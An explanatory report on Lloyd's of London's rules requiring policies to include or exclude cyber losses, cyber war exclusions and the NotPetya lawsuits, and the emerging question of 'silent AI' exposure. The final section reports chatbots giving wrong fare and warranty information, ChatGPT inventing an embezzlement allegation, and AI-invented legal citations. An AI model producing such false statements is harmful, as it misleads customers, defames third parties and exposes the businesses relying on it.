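# Lloyd's of London's silent cyber rules and the question of silent AI exposure

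## How Lloyd's came to require every policy to include or exclude cyber losses, 2015 to 2021

Silent cyber, also called non-affirmative cyber, is an insurer's exposure to cyber losses under a policy that neither expressly includes nor excludes them. Affirmative cover is cover that the policy expressly grants. Between January 2020 and July 2021, Lloyd's of London, a market for specialist insurance and reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy for themselves), phased in a rule that required its insurers to either cover or exclude cyber losses in writing. The rule applied to classes of business from fine art to medical malpractice. Insurers now ask whether their policies have the same silent exposure to losses from artificial intelligence.

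### How a policy covers a cyber loss without naming it

Lloyd's is a marketplace, not an insurance company. It had more than 80 syndicates when Euronews (2019) reported on the new rule. A syndicate is a pool of capital that takes on risks and pays the claims, and a firm called a managing agent runs it. The Corporation of Lloyd's makes the market's rules through byelaws and market bulletins, which are formal notices to the managing agents.

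Several syndicates often share one large risk, each taking a percentage on the same document, the slip. One vague wording can therefore expose many syndicates to the same loss. Adsensa, a firm that reviewed a small sample of the market's reinsurance contracts in 2016, argued that this made the market's worst probable loss hard to calculate. Between 41% and 68% of the contracts it reviewed had no cyber terms, according to Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Has Potentially Large Exposure to Catastrophic Cyber Attack* (2016).

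Property policies can be unclear about cyber losses because of how they define what they cover. A "named perils" policy lists the causes of loss it covers, such as fire and storm. An "all risks" policy covers physical loss or damage from any cause it does not exclude. Suppose a corrupted controller overheats a furnace and the building burns. If no exclusion applies, an all-risks insurer probably has to pay for the damage. A named-perils insurer may have to pay too, since the policy covers fire whatever started it. The underwriter may never have considered the controller or included the risk in the premium.

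Cases are harder when a cyber event causes no obvious physical damage, such as a fire. In *London Market Cyber Exclusions* (2020), the broker BMS pointed to possible large disputes over whether a client's data counts as tangible property.

### The regulator's first review, and NotPetya

Lloyd's had earlier taken a narrower look at cyber exposure. After a consultation in October 2014, it focused mainly on cyber-attack and largely left out computer accidents. It noted that an attack could cause property damage, injury or financial loss in any class of business.

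The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers' financial soundness, then ran its own review from October 2015 to June 2016. In November 2016, its director of general insurance sent the results to chief executives in a letter, *Cyber underwriting risk* (Moulder, 2016). Moulder reported that almost everyone accepted silent cyber could produce large losses, but most firms had no robust way to measure or manage it. Property underwriters knew that one attack might hit many clients but had not widely excluded cyber losses. Aviation underwriters were comfortable covering cyber losses implicitly because they thought the risk was zero or close to it, an argument Moulder called concerning.

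In the letter, Moulder gave directors' and officers' insurance as an example of a policy that he thought could not reasonably exclude cyber losses, because it covers the broad range of claims that company leaders face. He also expected silent exposure to grow as cyber attacks became better known, because insurers would find it harder to argue that an all-risks policy had never been meant to cover them.

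In June 2017, the Russian government released NotPetya, data-destroying malware that infected hundreds of organisations in dozens of countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020), which estimated total losses at about $10 billion. BMS said the shipping company Maersk came to a standstill within seven minutes and lost almost all its data, including back-ups.

NotPetya cost insurers more than $3 billion, according to Property Claim Services (PCS), a unit of the data company Verisk that estimates losses across the insurance industry. In November 2018 PCS attributed roughly 90% of the insured loss to silent cyber (Evans, 2018, *Petya cyber industry loss passes $3bn driven by Merck & silent cyber*). The pharmaceutical company Merck alone accounted for $2 billion, of which $1.75 billion was silent. By July 2019 PCS attributed about 85% of the total to property policies with no affirmative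 cyber cover (Verisk, 2019, *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*). The two percentages are compatible, because the first counts silent losses in every line of insurance and the second counts property only. Most of the loss was business interruption, meaning income lost while a company cannot operate, but the reinsurance news site Artemis also noted small losses under professional liability and kidnap and ransom policies.

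These silent shares of 85% or 90% are a poor guide to cyber events in general, because two claims made up more than 80% of NotPetya's insured loss. Without them, Verisk remarked, NotPetya would have cost insurers about as much as a particularly severe hailstorm in a single US state. WannaCry, another malware outbreak of 2017, did an estimated $4 billion of economic damage but cost insurers only $50–60 million. NotPetya did show that one piece of malware could produce a billion-dollar claim on a property policy. Some insurers invoked their war exclusions and refused to pay, and the disputes went to court.

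### From expectation to mandate

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published its formal expectations on 5 July 2017, days after the attack, though work on them had begun earlier. Its *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* (2017), or SS4/17, supplied the definitions the market still uses. Affirmative cyber risk comes from policies that "explicitly include coverage for cyber risk", and non-affirmative risk from policies that "do not explicitly include or exclude" it. The PRA expected firms to reduce their unintended exposure, and suggested raising premiums and offering explicit cover, introducing robust exclusions, or setting specific limits.

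Officially, the PRA had no preference among these options. It wrote that it was not a pricing regulator and did not seek to design products. But a firm that wanted to offer cyber cover at no extra premium had to show that its board had confirmed a comprehensive assessment of the possible losses. Excluding cyber losses did not require this, which may help to explain underwriters' later choices.

In May 2018 the PRA surveyed firms to check their progress. Its director of insurance supervision reported the results on 30 January 2019 in *Cyber underwriting risk* (Sweeney, 2019). Firms broadly agreed that liability, financial, motor, and accident and health policies were exposed, but their estimates of the silent exposure in property, marine, aviation and transport policies ranged from zero to the full policy limits. Some of that variation reflected real differences between portfolios, but Sweeney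 thought much of it reflected differences in how firms perceived the risk.

Some firms' stress tests produced cyber losses comparable with those from major US natural catastrophes. Most firms were confident that their reinsurance would cover a large silent cyber loss, often without enough evidence. Claims departments struggled to recognise silent cyber claims. Sweeney told insurers to draw up action plans, with milestones and dates, by mid-2019.

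Lloyd's went further on 4 July 2019 with market bulletin Y5258. The PRA had asked for less unintended exposure, and Lloyd's now required clear wording in every policy. Dunn (2019), in *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures*, set out the terms:

- Cyber risk means "any risk where the losses are cyber-related", whether they arise from malicious acts, such as an attack or malicious code, or from non-malicious ones, such as lost data, accidents and omissions. The assets involved may be tangible or intangible. This follows the PRA's definition and is much wider than the focus on attacks that Lloyd's had settled on after 2014.
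- Every policy must either affirm cyber cover or exclude it. Lloyd's did not say which.
- A policy with no exclusion and no express grant of cover counts as non-affirmative, and the underwriter must fix it. An underwriter therefore could not claim that an all-risks wording was already clear because it covered everything it did not exclude.
- Where local law or regulation forbids a change of wording, the managing agent must assume, when it adds up its exposure, that the policy does cover cyber losses. Whether the policy really covers them remains a question for the local courts.

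The last rule keeps the exposure in the insurer's accounts even where the contract has to stay silent on cyber losses. Many Lloyd's policies come through coverholders, outside firms authorized to accept business for a syndicate. The rules also let a policy written under an older coverholder agreement stay silent until that agreement was renewed.

Y5258 fixed a date only for property damage to the client's own assets. Underwriters in other lines had complained, and Insurance Insider's *Lloyd's stands its ground on silent cyber plan* reported a "minor concession" to the worry that third-party lines in particular lacked wordings for either choice. A second bulletin, Y5277, set the full timetable in January 2020. The broker Marsh listed the classes in *Recent Clarifications in Traditional Insurance Lines* (2020):

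| Policies starting on or after | Examples of classes |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2020 | Property, power generation, marine hull, fine art, terrorism |
| 1 July 2020 | Accident and health, space, crime, political risks, property catastrophe reinsurance |
| 1 January 2021 | Directors' and officers', professional indemnity, airline, motor, general liability |
| 1 July 2021 | Liability reinsurance treaties, US employers' liability |

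### One factory fire under three policies

The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), the trade body of the managing agents, wrote model clauses for underwriters. LMA5400, the *Property Cyber and Data Endorsement*, and LMA5401, the *Property Cyber and Data Exclusion*, became standard references for property insurance. An endorsement is a document that changes a policy's terms. Both clauses are dated 11 November 2019 and depend on two definitions. A Cyber Act is an "unauthorised, malicious or criminal act" involving a computer system, or the threat or hoax of such an act. A Cyber Incident is an error or omission in using a computer system, or the system's failure or unavailability.

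Suppose an engineer loads a faulty update into the controller of a furnace. The furnace overheats and the factory burns down.

Under a silent all-risks policy, the owner has a good claim for the building and, if the policy includes business interruption, for the lost production. The insurer can argue that it never meant to cover software errors, but the policy has no exclusion for them.

The claim fails under LMA5401 because the clause excludes any loss "directly or indirectly" caused by a Cyber Act or a Cyber Incident, and the faulty update is a Cyber Incident.

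LMA5400 starts with the same exclusion, then restores part of the cover through what insurers call a write-back. Its second paragraph covers physical loss or damage to insured property from a fire or explosion that directly results from a Cyber Incident, so the owner recovers the cost of the building. The write-back mentions only physical loss and damage, so it does not appear to cover the lost production. In the *Silent Cyber White paper* (2020) from Airmic, the British association of risk managers, Lyndsey Bauer of the broker Paragon read LMA5400 as leaving all cyber-related business interruption to the cyber market. If the furnace had overheated and cracked without catching fire, the owner would have recovered nothing under this paragraph.

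If a hacker causes the same fire by changing the controller's settings, the silent policy still covers it unless another exclusion applies, such as the one for war. LMA5401 still excludes it. LMA5400 now excludes it too, because the write-back does not apply when a Cyber Act causes or contributes to the incident.

Both clauses apply "regardless of any other cause or event contributing concurrently", and the computer system involved can belong to "the Insured or any other party". Read literally, LMA5401 could exclude damage from a fire that began with bad wiring and spread because a contractor's alarm software was down. BMS pointed out that under LMA5401 a client whose servers burn in an ordinary fire has no cover for the data on them, whereas LMA5400 at least covers the cost of new media and of copying the data from back-ups.

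The comparison with a silent policy also overlooks the cyber clauses in use before 2020. According to BMS, the main ones in the London property market since January 2001 had been NMA2914 and NMA2915. They excluded damage from computer viruses, whether introduced by malice or by accident, but restored cover for resulting fire and explosion in either case. This seems inconsistent with Moulder's finding in 2016 that property insurers had no widespread cyber exclusions. Perhaps the PRA did not count the old clauses because they left too much covered. For a client who had one of them, though, the move to LMA5400 took away cover that the policy had expressly given for fires that hackers start with a virus.

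### The complaint about blanket exclusions

In *Affirmative cyber language great for brokers, as long as coverage options remain* (Moorcraft, 2020), a broker welcomed the rule so long as insurers did not use it to put blanket exclusions across a whole portfolio. By June 2020 Marsh was telling clients that insurers were "generally defaulting towards broad exclusionary language", and that buying a separate cyber policy might not close the gaps. In September PropertyCasualty360's *Growth in 5G and IoT presents new cyber threats* (2020) reported that insurers were choosing to exclude cyber losses in most product lines. Brokers and buyers' associations have an interest in wide cover, so they may overstate the problem, but the clause texts support their claim that the exclusions were broad.

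Marsh also blamed Lloyd's definition of cyber risk, which used the word "cyber" without defining it and distinguished malicious from non-malicious events. Marsh thought the useful distinction was between physical and non-physical loss. Property insurers would keep paying for fires, whatever part a computer had played, and cyber insurers would pay for lost data and stalled networks. LMA5400 uses Lloyd's distinction, which is why it treats the two factory fires differently.

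Clients at Lloyd's could negotiate which cyber clause went into a policy, but they could not go without one. Any syndicate that agreed to a policy that neither included nor excluded cyber losses would break the rule. Intelligent Insurer's *LMA publishes cyber property and marine clauses to aid market clarity* reported that the LMA called its clauses "purely illustrative" and left members free to amend them. *The noise about silent cyber insurance coverage* (2020), by the law firm Covington, advised policyholders to resist new exclusions and to consider moving to an insurer that would not insist on them.

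Lloyd's defended the rule in its *Year in review* for 2019, which explained that insurers had not designed most traditional policies for cyber risks and that customers needed clarity because losses could be widespread. In 2022 Lloyd's added that it wanted cyber cover placed with underwriters who had the right expertise. This is a fair response to the complaint that cover was unclear, but it doesn't really address the brokers' point that a clearly worded policy can still leave a client without cover.

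### Compliance, and where the cover went

Underwriters said they had complied, and Lloyd's asked them to attest to it four times between January 2020 and January 2022. In December 2022, Lloyd's told an advisory committee of the US Treasury in a presentation, *Cyber Underwriting* (2022), that 97.2% of policies at Lloyd's had a clarifying clause and that its library of wordings held more than 300 cyber clauses. By the 97.2% figure, few policies were still silent on cyber losses. But the figure counts clauses that include those losses together with clauses that exclude them, so it doesn't show how many clients kept their cover.

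The Lloyd's Market Association's *Published LMA Model Cyber Clauses* (2026), a table dated 19 March 2026, gives a rough idea of which clauses the market expected underwriters to need. The specific clauses for direct property insurance are all exclusions, some with a limited write-back. Employers' liability has only affirmations. Ordinary directors' and officers' insurance has a full affirmation and one with a limited exclusion, much as one would expect from Moulder's letter. The table doesn't show what underwriters sold, since a property underwriter who wants to affirm cover can still use a generic clause.

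The change spread well beyond Lloyd's. In *When silence is no longer golden* (2022), the law firm Allens wrote that insurers worldwide had moved to exclude cyber from all mainstream lines, and credited the London market's influence. The claim about all mainstream lines is probably too broad, because the LMA's table includes affirmations of cyber cover.

Cover for physical damage from cyber events had no obvious replacement. Cyber insurers had built their policies around data breaches and network outages, and many excluded property damage. Simon Meech of BMS told an Insurance Times roundtable in January 2023 that Lloyd's may have "created the problem". He thought property underwriters had carried a very rare risk for decades and could have continued. Instead, a company needing hundreds of millions of pounds of property cover could get perhaps £50 million for cyber damage, at a very high price.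 Lindsey Nelson of the cyber insurer CFC wanted physical damage kept out of cyber policies altogether. She said that a team that negotiates with ransomware gangs cannot put out a fire, and that cyber insurers do not collect enough premium to absorb property losses.

Some cover has since returned. Marsh's *Silent cyber* estimates that a buyer could in theory find about $500 million of cover worldwide for cyber damage to any one risk, and could count on about half that. According to Business Insurance's *Cyber threats prompt shift in property cover*, the property insurer FM pays for physical damage from cyberattacks up to the full policy limit, and Beazley offers up to $100 million as an extension to cyber policies. Ryan Griffin of the broker McGill and Partners, quoted in the same article, calls such cover "relatively inexpensive" in the London market. That is hard to reconcile with Meech's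 account, though prices change with the market and depend heavily on the client's size. The gap in cover is worst for the largest risks. Scott Bailey of CFC said the cyber market probably could not cover all of an energy plant insured for $1.5 billion, while the property market easily could if enough insurers there were willing.

Reinsurance helps to explain why more policies do not affirm cyber cover. An insurer that affirms it while its own reinsurers exclude it carries all of the risk. *Closing the Protection Gap*, by Loke, Hughes and Punni, reports that when insurers and risk managers met in early 2026, attempts to design something broader kept coming back to "property with cyber exclusions, cyber with property exclusions", because that was what the reinsurance treaties would support.

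## Excluding state-backed cyber attacks, 2022 to 2026

Lloyd's introduced its silent cyber rule after the 2017 NotPetya attack, too late to change the policies under which victims claimed. Merck and the snack company Mondelez sued the insurers that had refused their claims under war exclusions, and both cases lasted years.

### The NotPetya lawsuits

Merck held 26 all-risks property policies, with total limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. NotPetya entered its network through an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and infected about 10,000 machines in ninety seconds and more than 40,000 in all. The policies counted the "destruction, distortion or corruption" of data as physical damage, so Merck had a valid claim unless an exclusion applied. (That wording comes close to an express grant of cyber cover, although PCS counted most of Merck's loss as silent.)

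The insurers relied on an exclusion for loss "caused by hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. They conceded that "warlike" might not apply, but argued that "hostile" meant any act of ill will with a government behind it. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded that Russia was very likely behind the attack.

A trial judge ruled for Merck in December 2021. The judge noted that the exclusion had read much the same for many years and that the insurers "did nothing to change the language" as cyberattacks became more common. The appeal court agreed in May 2023, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). New Jersey courts read exclusions narrowly and resolve doubts in the client's favour, and the appeal judges held that this exclusion required military action. Courts had applied war exclusions in older cases where the loss had a clear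 link to war, such as the sinking of the Lusitania or a fire that a military flare started at a milk plant near Saigon. The appeal judges found no such link in an attack through a civilian firm's accounting software, whether or not a government had launched it. The courts therefore never decided whether Russia was responsible. The appeal judges also declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might apply to.

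The law firm Kennedys argued in *What is Hostile or Warlike* that the trial ruling was wrong because the judge had read an undefined idea of "traditional" warfare into the clause and ignored the word "hostile". The phrase "in time of peace" lends that argument some support, though a state can also use its military in peacetime.

New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. By then many insurers had settled, and eight were still contesting about $700 million. The last of them settled on 3 January 2024, just before oral argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024). The terms are confidential.

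Mondelez had claimed more than $100 million from Zurich American for damage to 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The policy's exclusion also used the phrase "hostile or warlike action", but it was broader than Merck's. Masters (2022), in a presentation on the case, quoted wording that excluded loss "directly or indirectly" caused by such action, regardless of any other cause. An Illinois jury might have tested those extra words, but the parties settled on 27 October 2022, the day their two-week trial was due to close, according to Wood (2022), in *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*.

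### What Lloyd's required, and what it did not

The LMA published four model exclusions for cyber war in November 2021, days before the first Merck ruling. On 16 August 2022, Lloyd's made an exclusion of this kind compulsory in market bulletin Y5381. The requirement applied to standalone cyber policies from 31 March 2023. The silent cyber rule had let underwriters choose whether to cover or exclude cyber losses, but the bulletin removed that choice for the most damaging state-backed attacks.

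Lloyd's was concerned that losses from such attacks could exceed what insurers are able to absorb. A state may attack another precisely to disrupt its functioning, as Lloyd's later explained in *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024), and so may design the attack to make many systems fail together. Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* lists the five minimum requirements. The clause must:

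1. exclude losses from war, declared or not, unless the policy has a separate war exclusion;
2. exclude losses from state-backed cyber attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities;
3. make clear whether the policy covers computer systems outside the impaired state;
4. set out a "robust basis" on which insurer and client agree how to attribute an attack to a state;
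5. define all key terms clearly.

Outside war, the second requirement applies only to state-backed attacks that cause significant impairment. If a foreign intelligence service wipes one retailer's computers and the country carries on as normal, a Lloyd's insurer may cover the loss. Marsh McLennan's *A cyber continuum* made this point soon after the bulletin appeared. Many people nevertheless thought the bulletin banned cover for every state-backed attack. Its wording encouraged the mistake, because it first called for a clause excluding losses from "any state backed cyber-attack" and only then set out the narrower minimum. Dyson (2023) reported for S&P Global that this was still among the most common misreadings the broker Willis Towers Watson encountered, although only one of the LMA's model clauses excluded all state cyber activity.

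### One attack under four types of clause

Lloyd's let insurers write their own exclusions, and they wrote dozens. Bulletin Y5433, of 14 May 2024, sorts them into seven types.

Suppose a state-backed attack shuts down the hospitals and payment systems of country A. The malware spreads to a manufacturer in country B and stops its factories for two weeks, while B itself keeps functioning. The manufacturer has a standalone cyber policy, and all its computers are in B.

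| Clause in the manufacturer's policy | No war | Attack is part of a war that does not involve B |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1: excludes every state-backed attack | No cover | No cover |
| Type 2: excludes attacks in war, and all losses from attacks that significantly impair a state | No cover | No cover |
| Type 3: as Type 2, but outside war keeps cover for losses beyond the impaired state | Cover | No cover |
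| Type 4: as Type 3, but also keeps cover for wartime attacks outside the warring states | Cover | Cover |

Type 1 and Type 2 clauses have the same results here, but not when an attack causes no significant impairment. If a state attacked only the manufacturer, outside any war, a Type 1 clause would remove the cover and a Type 2 clause would not.

The most widely used model clause is the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, dated January 2023, which is a Type 3 clause despite its number. Its exception depends on where the computers physically are, and it also applies to systems that outside providers run for the client. If the manufacturer kept its order system in a data centre in A, it would lose cover for that part of the loss.

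The last column of the table assumes that the attack is "part of a war", or of the immediate preparation for one, and doesn't merely happen during a war. In *Cyber insurance*, the broker Lockton suggests that a wartime attack on a weapons maker would probably count as part of the war, but one on a drinks company probably would not. Lockton also thinks a company might keep cover for offices outside the warring states when malware spreads to them. That is hard to reconcile with the LMA's Type 3 clause, which, unlike a Type 4 clause, has no geographical exception for wartime attacks.

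NotPetya would have been difficult to judge under a Type 3 clause. If the attack significantly impaired Ukraine but was not part of a war, the clause would have kept cover for computers in the United States. But Russia and Ukraine had been in armed conflict since 2014, and an insurer could have argued that the attack was part of it.

Lloyd's has barred Type 4 clauses since January 2025. From April 2024 until then, only syndicates it rated "Advanced" could use them, and only on renewals. Lloyd's also bars Type 7, which means a non-compliant clause or no clause, and is letting its temporary exemptions (Type 6) expire. Types 1, 2, 3 and 5 remain available. Type 5 replaces the significant impairment test with two others, based on whether a state responded with force and whether the attack had a broad impact on infrastructure. Managing agents report twice a year on which types they use.

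### Proving that a state was responsible

States rarely admit to cyberattacks, and under the LMA's 2023 clauses an insurer must prove who was behind an attack to use the exclusion. Both sides must consider "objectively reasonable evidence", which may include an official statement by the government of the country where the affected computers are. That statement isn't conclusive, and if the client disputes the insurer's attribution, a court or arbitrator decides.

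The LMA's 2021 version, *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, gave governments a larger role by making the affected country's own attribution the "primary but not exclusive factor" in deciding who was responsible. Clifford Chance pointed out that a government may keep its evidence secret, blame a rival for political reasons, or stay silent because naming the attacker would deprive its own businesses of insurance payouts. The 2023 wording reduces these problems by giving less weight to a government's silence. But it doesn't set a standard for how much evidence is enough, and Clifford Chance doubted that the clauses provided the "robust basis" that Lloyd's had asked for.

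Some clauses do not address attribution. According to the Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025), managing agents who use such a clause can still comply if they explain to Lloyd's how they expect to deal with attribution. That may satisfy Lloyd's, but the client has not agreed to that approach.

Attributing an attack to a state also takes time. In *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026), the law firm Simmons & Simmons suggested that insurers might pay for the emergency response while reserving the right to refuse the rest of the claim. A client whose factories had stopped could still wait a long time for the larger payment.

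In March 2026 Handala, a group linked to Iran, said it had wiped more than 200,000 systems at Stryker, an American maker of medical devices, as Araullo (2026) reported in *Stryker cyberattack tests insurers' war exclusion boundaries*. To rely on the LMA's Type 3 clause, an insurer that could name the attacker would still have to show that a state directed the group, and that the attack was part of a war or had a "major detrimental impact" on a state. The clause doesn't define that phrase. One company's losses would probably not qualify, so the insurer would have to show that the attack was part of the war then under way in the Middle East. Stryker's $450 million contract with the US Department of Defense might help it do so.

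An English judgment of July 2026 may help insurers rely on war exclusions without proving who carried out an attack. The Commercial Court in London dismissed a €579 million claim by the operator of the Nord Stream 1 gas pipelines for the explosions that disabled them in 2022. According to *Nord Stream* (2026), a summary by Brick Court Chambers, whose barristers acted for the insurers, the experts agreed on four possible culprits: Russia, the United States, the Ukrainian state, or Ukrainians acting outside it. The court did not have to decide which was responsible, because the war would have been a significant cause of the explosions in each case. The law firm Stewarts expects insurers to use the ruling in other disputes over wording that excludes loss "directly or indirectly" caused by war.

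The LMA's cyber clauses use similar words for war in general. An insurer could therefore argue that a patriotic hacker's attack arose indirectly from a war, without proving that any state directed it. A client could answer that the clauses have separate paragraphs for cyber operations, which require state involvement, and that those paragraphs would be nearly pointless if the general words already covered wartime hacking.

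No court appears to have ruled on the new clauses. Simmons & Simmons described the cyber wordings as "largely untested" in March 2026, and Lockton knew of no insurer that had refused a claim under a cyber policy because of a war exclusion. The LMA's *Cyber war clauses* confirms only that the clauses it lists meet Lloyd's requirements, and gives no advice on whether they will work in a dispute.

### Whether Lloyd's put itself at a disadvantage

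The rule applied to Lloyd's syndicates but not to their rivals outside Lloyd's. Some syndicates thought it made them uncompetitive, according to DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024). Dyson found brokers annoyed that Lloyd's had acted alone. Glyn Thoms of Willis Towers Watson warned that if buyers stopped seeing value in cyber insurance, that would threaten the market more than a catastrophic attack would.

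Munich Re, the leading reinsurer of cyber risks, was an important ally for Lloyd's. It was for a time the only reinsurer to take a public position, according to Insurance Insider's *War exclusions debate to dominate 1.1 cyber treaty renewals*, and it wrote to the insurers it covers that it would take "necessary steps" to keep the war risk it accepted within its limits. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) follows the structure of a Type 3 clause but is somewhat more favorable to insurers on attribution, since they may rely on a "reasonable inference" when the affected state has not named an attacker. Munich Re had its own reasons for supporting Lloyd's, as it had been a defendant in Merck's lawsuit. Its position also mattered outside Lloyd's, because other insurers rely heavily on reinsurance for their cyber business too.

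By 2025 the LMA's list of compliant clauses included wordings from AIG, Zurich, Chubb and AXA XL. Most major insurers now have some form of cyber war exclusion, according to *Middle East conflict's cyber spillover tests limits of war wording and sanctions*, in Insurance Business. But Simmons & Simmons found that many policies outside Lloyd's still used war wording from before the Second World War. Clients may prefer the older wording, given how the New Jersey courts read similar wording in Merck's policies. The disadvantage to Lloyd's has probably shrunk since 2023 but remains.

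Large companies stack policies from several insurers to reach the limit they need. Araullo reported Marsh's warning that some had five or more different war exclusions in one stack. One layer could then cover an attack that the next layer excludes.

### Selling the excluded cover separately

In 2023 Patrick Tiernan, then chief of markets at Lloyd's, rejected the word "exclusions", saying "We class it as separation." He said Lloyd's wanted insurers to price and measure the risk of severe state-backed attacks separately from ordinary cyber cover, not to stop insuring it. Tom Draper of the cyber insurer Coalition thought nobody would have objected if Lloyd's had announced it was affirmatively covering cyber war. But that announcement would have required policies that insurers could sell, and Tiernan admitted that these had been slow to appear.

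Three years after the rule took effect, Canopius (2026), an insurer at Lloyd's, launched cover for state-sponsored cyber attacks that are part of a physical war or that significantly affect a country's operations outside one. Canopius offers it on a limited basis, alongside cyber policies on which it is the lead insurer. In July 2026 the insurer Antares backed a related product, developed with Canopius, for American suppliers of power, water and gas. Musselwhite (2026) reported in *Antares backs affirmative cyber war cover for US essential-services providers* that the product caps the total payout, both for each client and across all clients. Antares says that covering these attacks explicitly makes it less likely that payment of a claim will depend on a dispute over who was behind the attack. That is plausible when the same insurers provide both the ordinary cover and the war cover. If different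 insurers provide them, each may argue that the other should pay.

On 28 July 2026 Lloyd's created a separate risk code, WY, for affirmative cyber war cover, starting with the 2027 year of account (Bulletin Y5486, *Risk Codes Guidance and Mapping Notes*, 2026). Syndicates label every policy with a risk code so that Lloyd's can track what the market is insuring. They can use WY for a policy that covers only cyber war or for war cover attached to a standalone cyber policy. Lloyd's will not approve its use to bring back clauses of Types 4, 6 or 7. The manufacturer in country B would therefore have to buy its wartime protection as express cover, if it could find an insurer to sell it.

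## How the same question arose for AI losses

Silent AI is an insurer's exposure to AI-related losses under a policy that neither expressly includes nor excludes them. London insurance lawyers were using the term by May 2025, when *Silent AI cover* (Wilhelm, 2025) applied it to professional indemnity insurance. Professionals buy this insurance against claims for faulty advice or services, and in the United States it is called errors and omissions (E&O) insurance.

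The LMA had begun looking at the problem a year earlier, when it checked its model cyber clauses against a list of AI loss scenarios. In April 2026 the law firm DAC Beachcroft gave a presentation on silent AI to the LMA's Wordings Forum (Hopkins, 2026, *AI and Policy Wordings*). That June, Tom Hughes of the International Underwriting Association, a trade body for London insurers, said, "We're certainly talking about the risk of silent AI" (Insurance Times, 2026).

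### Three routes from AI to a claim

The first route to an AI loss is an attack. Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology* recounts how fraudsters used a deepfake of the chief financial officer of Arup, a British engineering firm, to obtain transfers of $25 million. John Farley of the broker Gallagher says in the firm's *AI liability not so silent* that cyber insurers generally affirm cover when criminals use AI as a weapon. But insurers wrote much of their fraud wording for hacked email accounts, so it may not cover a deepfake that works without anyone entering the company's network. The law firm Browne Jacobson noticed that many cyber policies also define a hacker as a "person", which would exclude an AI system acting on its own.

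AI can also fail without an attacker. Gallagher gives the example of a warehouse robot whose faulty routing software damages the racking or contributes to a fire. If an AI system stops working but damages nothing, the standard business interruption section of a property policy usually doesn't pay, because it requires physical damage. Browne Jacobson warned that insurers have added many extensions to that section, some of which might unintentionally cover an AI failure.

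On the third route, a loss arises without a system failure or an attack. A firm uses what an AI system produces, and the output becomes the firm's own advice, decision or promise. For example, an accountant passes on a wrong tax calculation, or an employer rejects applicants because a screening tool is biased. Most cyber policies pay only after a security incident or data breach, so they usually don't cover these losses.

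| Policy | How an AI loss could reach it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | AI-assisted hacking, poisoned training data, system downtime | A wrong answer is not a security incident |
| Professional indemnity | Wrong advice, designs or legal citations | Whether the AI tool is a service or a product |
| General liability | Injury, property damage or defamation | Purely financial losses usually fall outside it |
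| Directors' and officers' | Poor oversight of AI, or false claims about using it | Whether the insurer expected such claims |
| Employment practices | Discrimination in hiring or promotion | How the applicant frames the claim |

Directors' insurance shows how loosely the phrase "AI loss" can be used. Investors have sued companies for "AI-washing", or overstating their use of AI. Kennedys' *Silent AI* (2025) counts these suits among the risks hardest for insurers to foresee, yet a company sued for AI-washing may have used hardly any AI.

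### Who answers for what a chatbot writes

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a grieving passenger. The chatbot had wrongly said that the passenger could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

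The developer won in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it produced a false allegation that Walters had embezzled money. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and the journalist had not believed the allegation. The court also found no fault by OpenAI that would support the claim, and Walters had suffered no measurable loss.

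Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026) took these and other early rulings as signs that liability will tend to fall on the business that deploys AI rather than on the developer. The rulings offer limited support for that conclusion. *Moffatt* does not bind other courts, and *Walters* would have been a harder case if a reader had believed the output and acted on it. Neither case was an insurance dispute or required a court or tribunal to interpret a policy.

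AI developers' contracts can also leave the cost of a loss with the insurer of the business using the AI. Their standard terms typically cap the developer's liability at twelve months of fees and give no guarantee of performance, according to a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, summarised in Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). An insurer that pays a client's claim normally takes over the client's right to sue whoever caused the loss. If the client has signed such terms, the insurer may recover very little.

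For professionals, the liability is fairly clear. The Lloyd's Market Association's *The impact of artificial intelligence on the international E&O market* describes an English barrister who cited five non-existent cases. The court cut the costs awarded to the barrister's side by £7,000, and the judge said relying on AI-invented cases without checking them amounts to negligence. Professional indemnity insurance exists to cover negligence, and its usual wording does not distinguish mistakes made with AI from other mistakes. In the UK, insurers also have limited freedom to exclude such claims for solicitors, chartered accountants and surveyors, whose policies must meet minimum terms.

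### One mistake or ten thousand

The C$650 that Air Canada owed would have mattered little to any insurer, but a chatbot can make the same mistake with every customer who asks. A report by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and Armilla, which sells AI insurance, describes a chatbot that gives customers incorrect warranty commitments without any breach or malice (Lockton Re, 2026).

Suppose a chatbot error of this kind costs 10,000 customers £600 each, and the company has to compensate them all. It owes £6 million. Its liability policy covers the loss, with a £10,000 deductible for each claim and a £5 million limit.

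If each customer counts as a separate claim, every claim is below the deductible, so the insurer pays nothing and the company pays the whole £6 million. If all the customers count as one claim, the deductible applies only once, so the insurer pays its full £5 million and the company pays the remaining £1 million.

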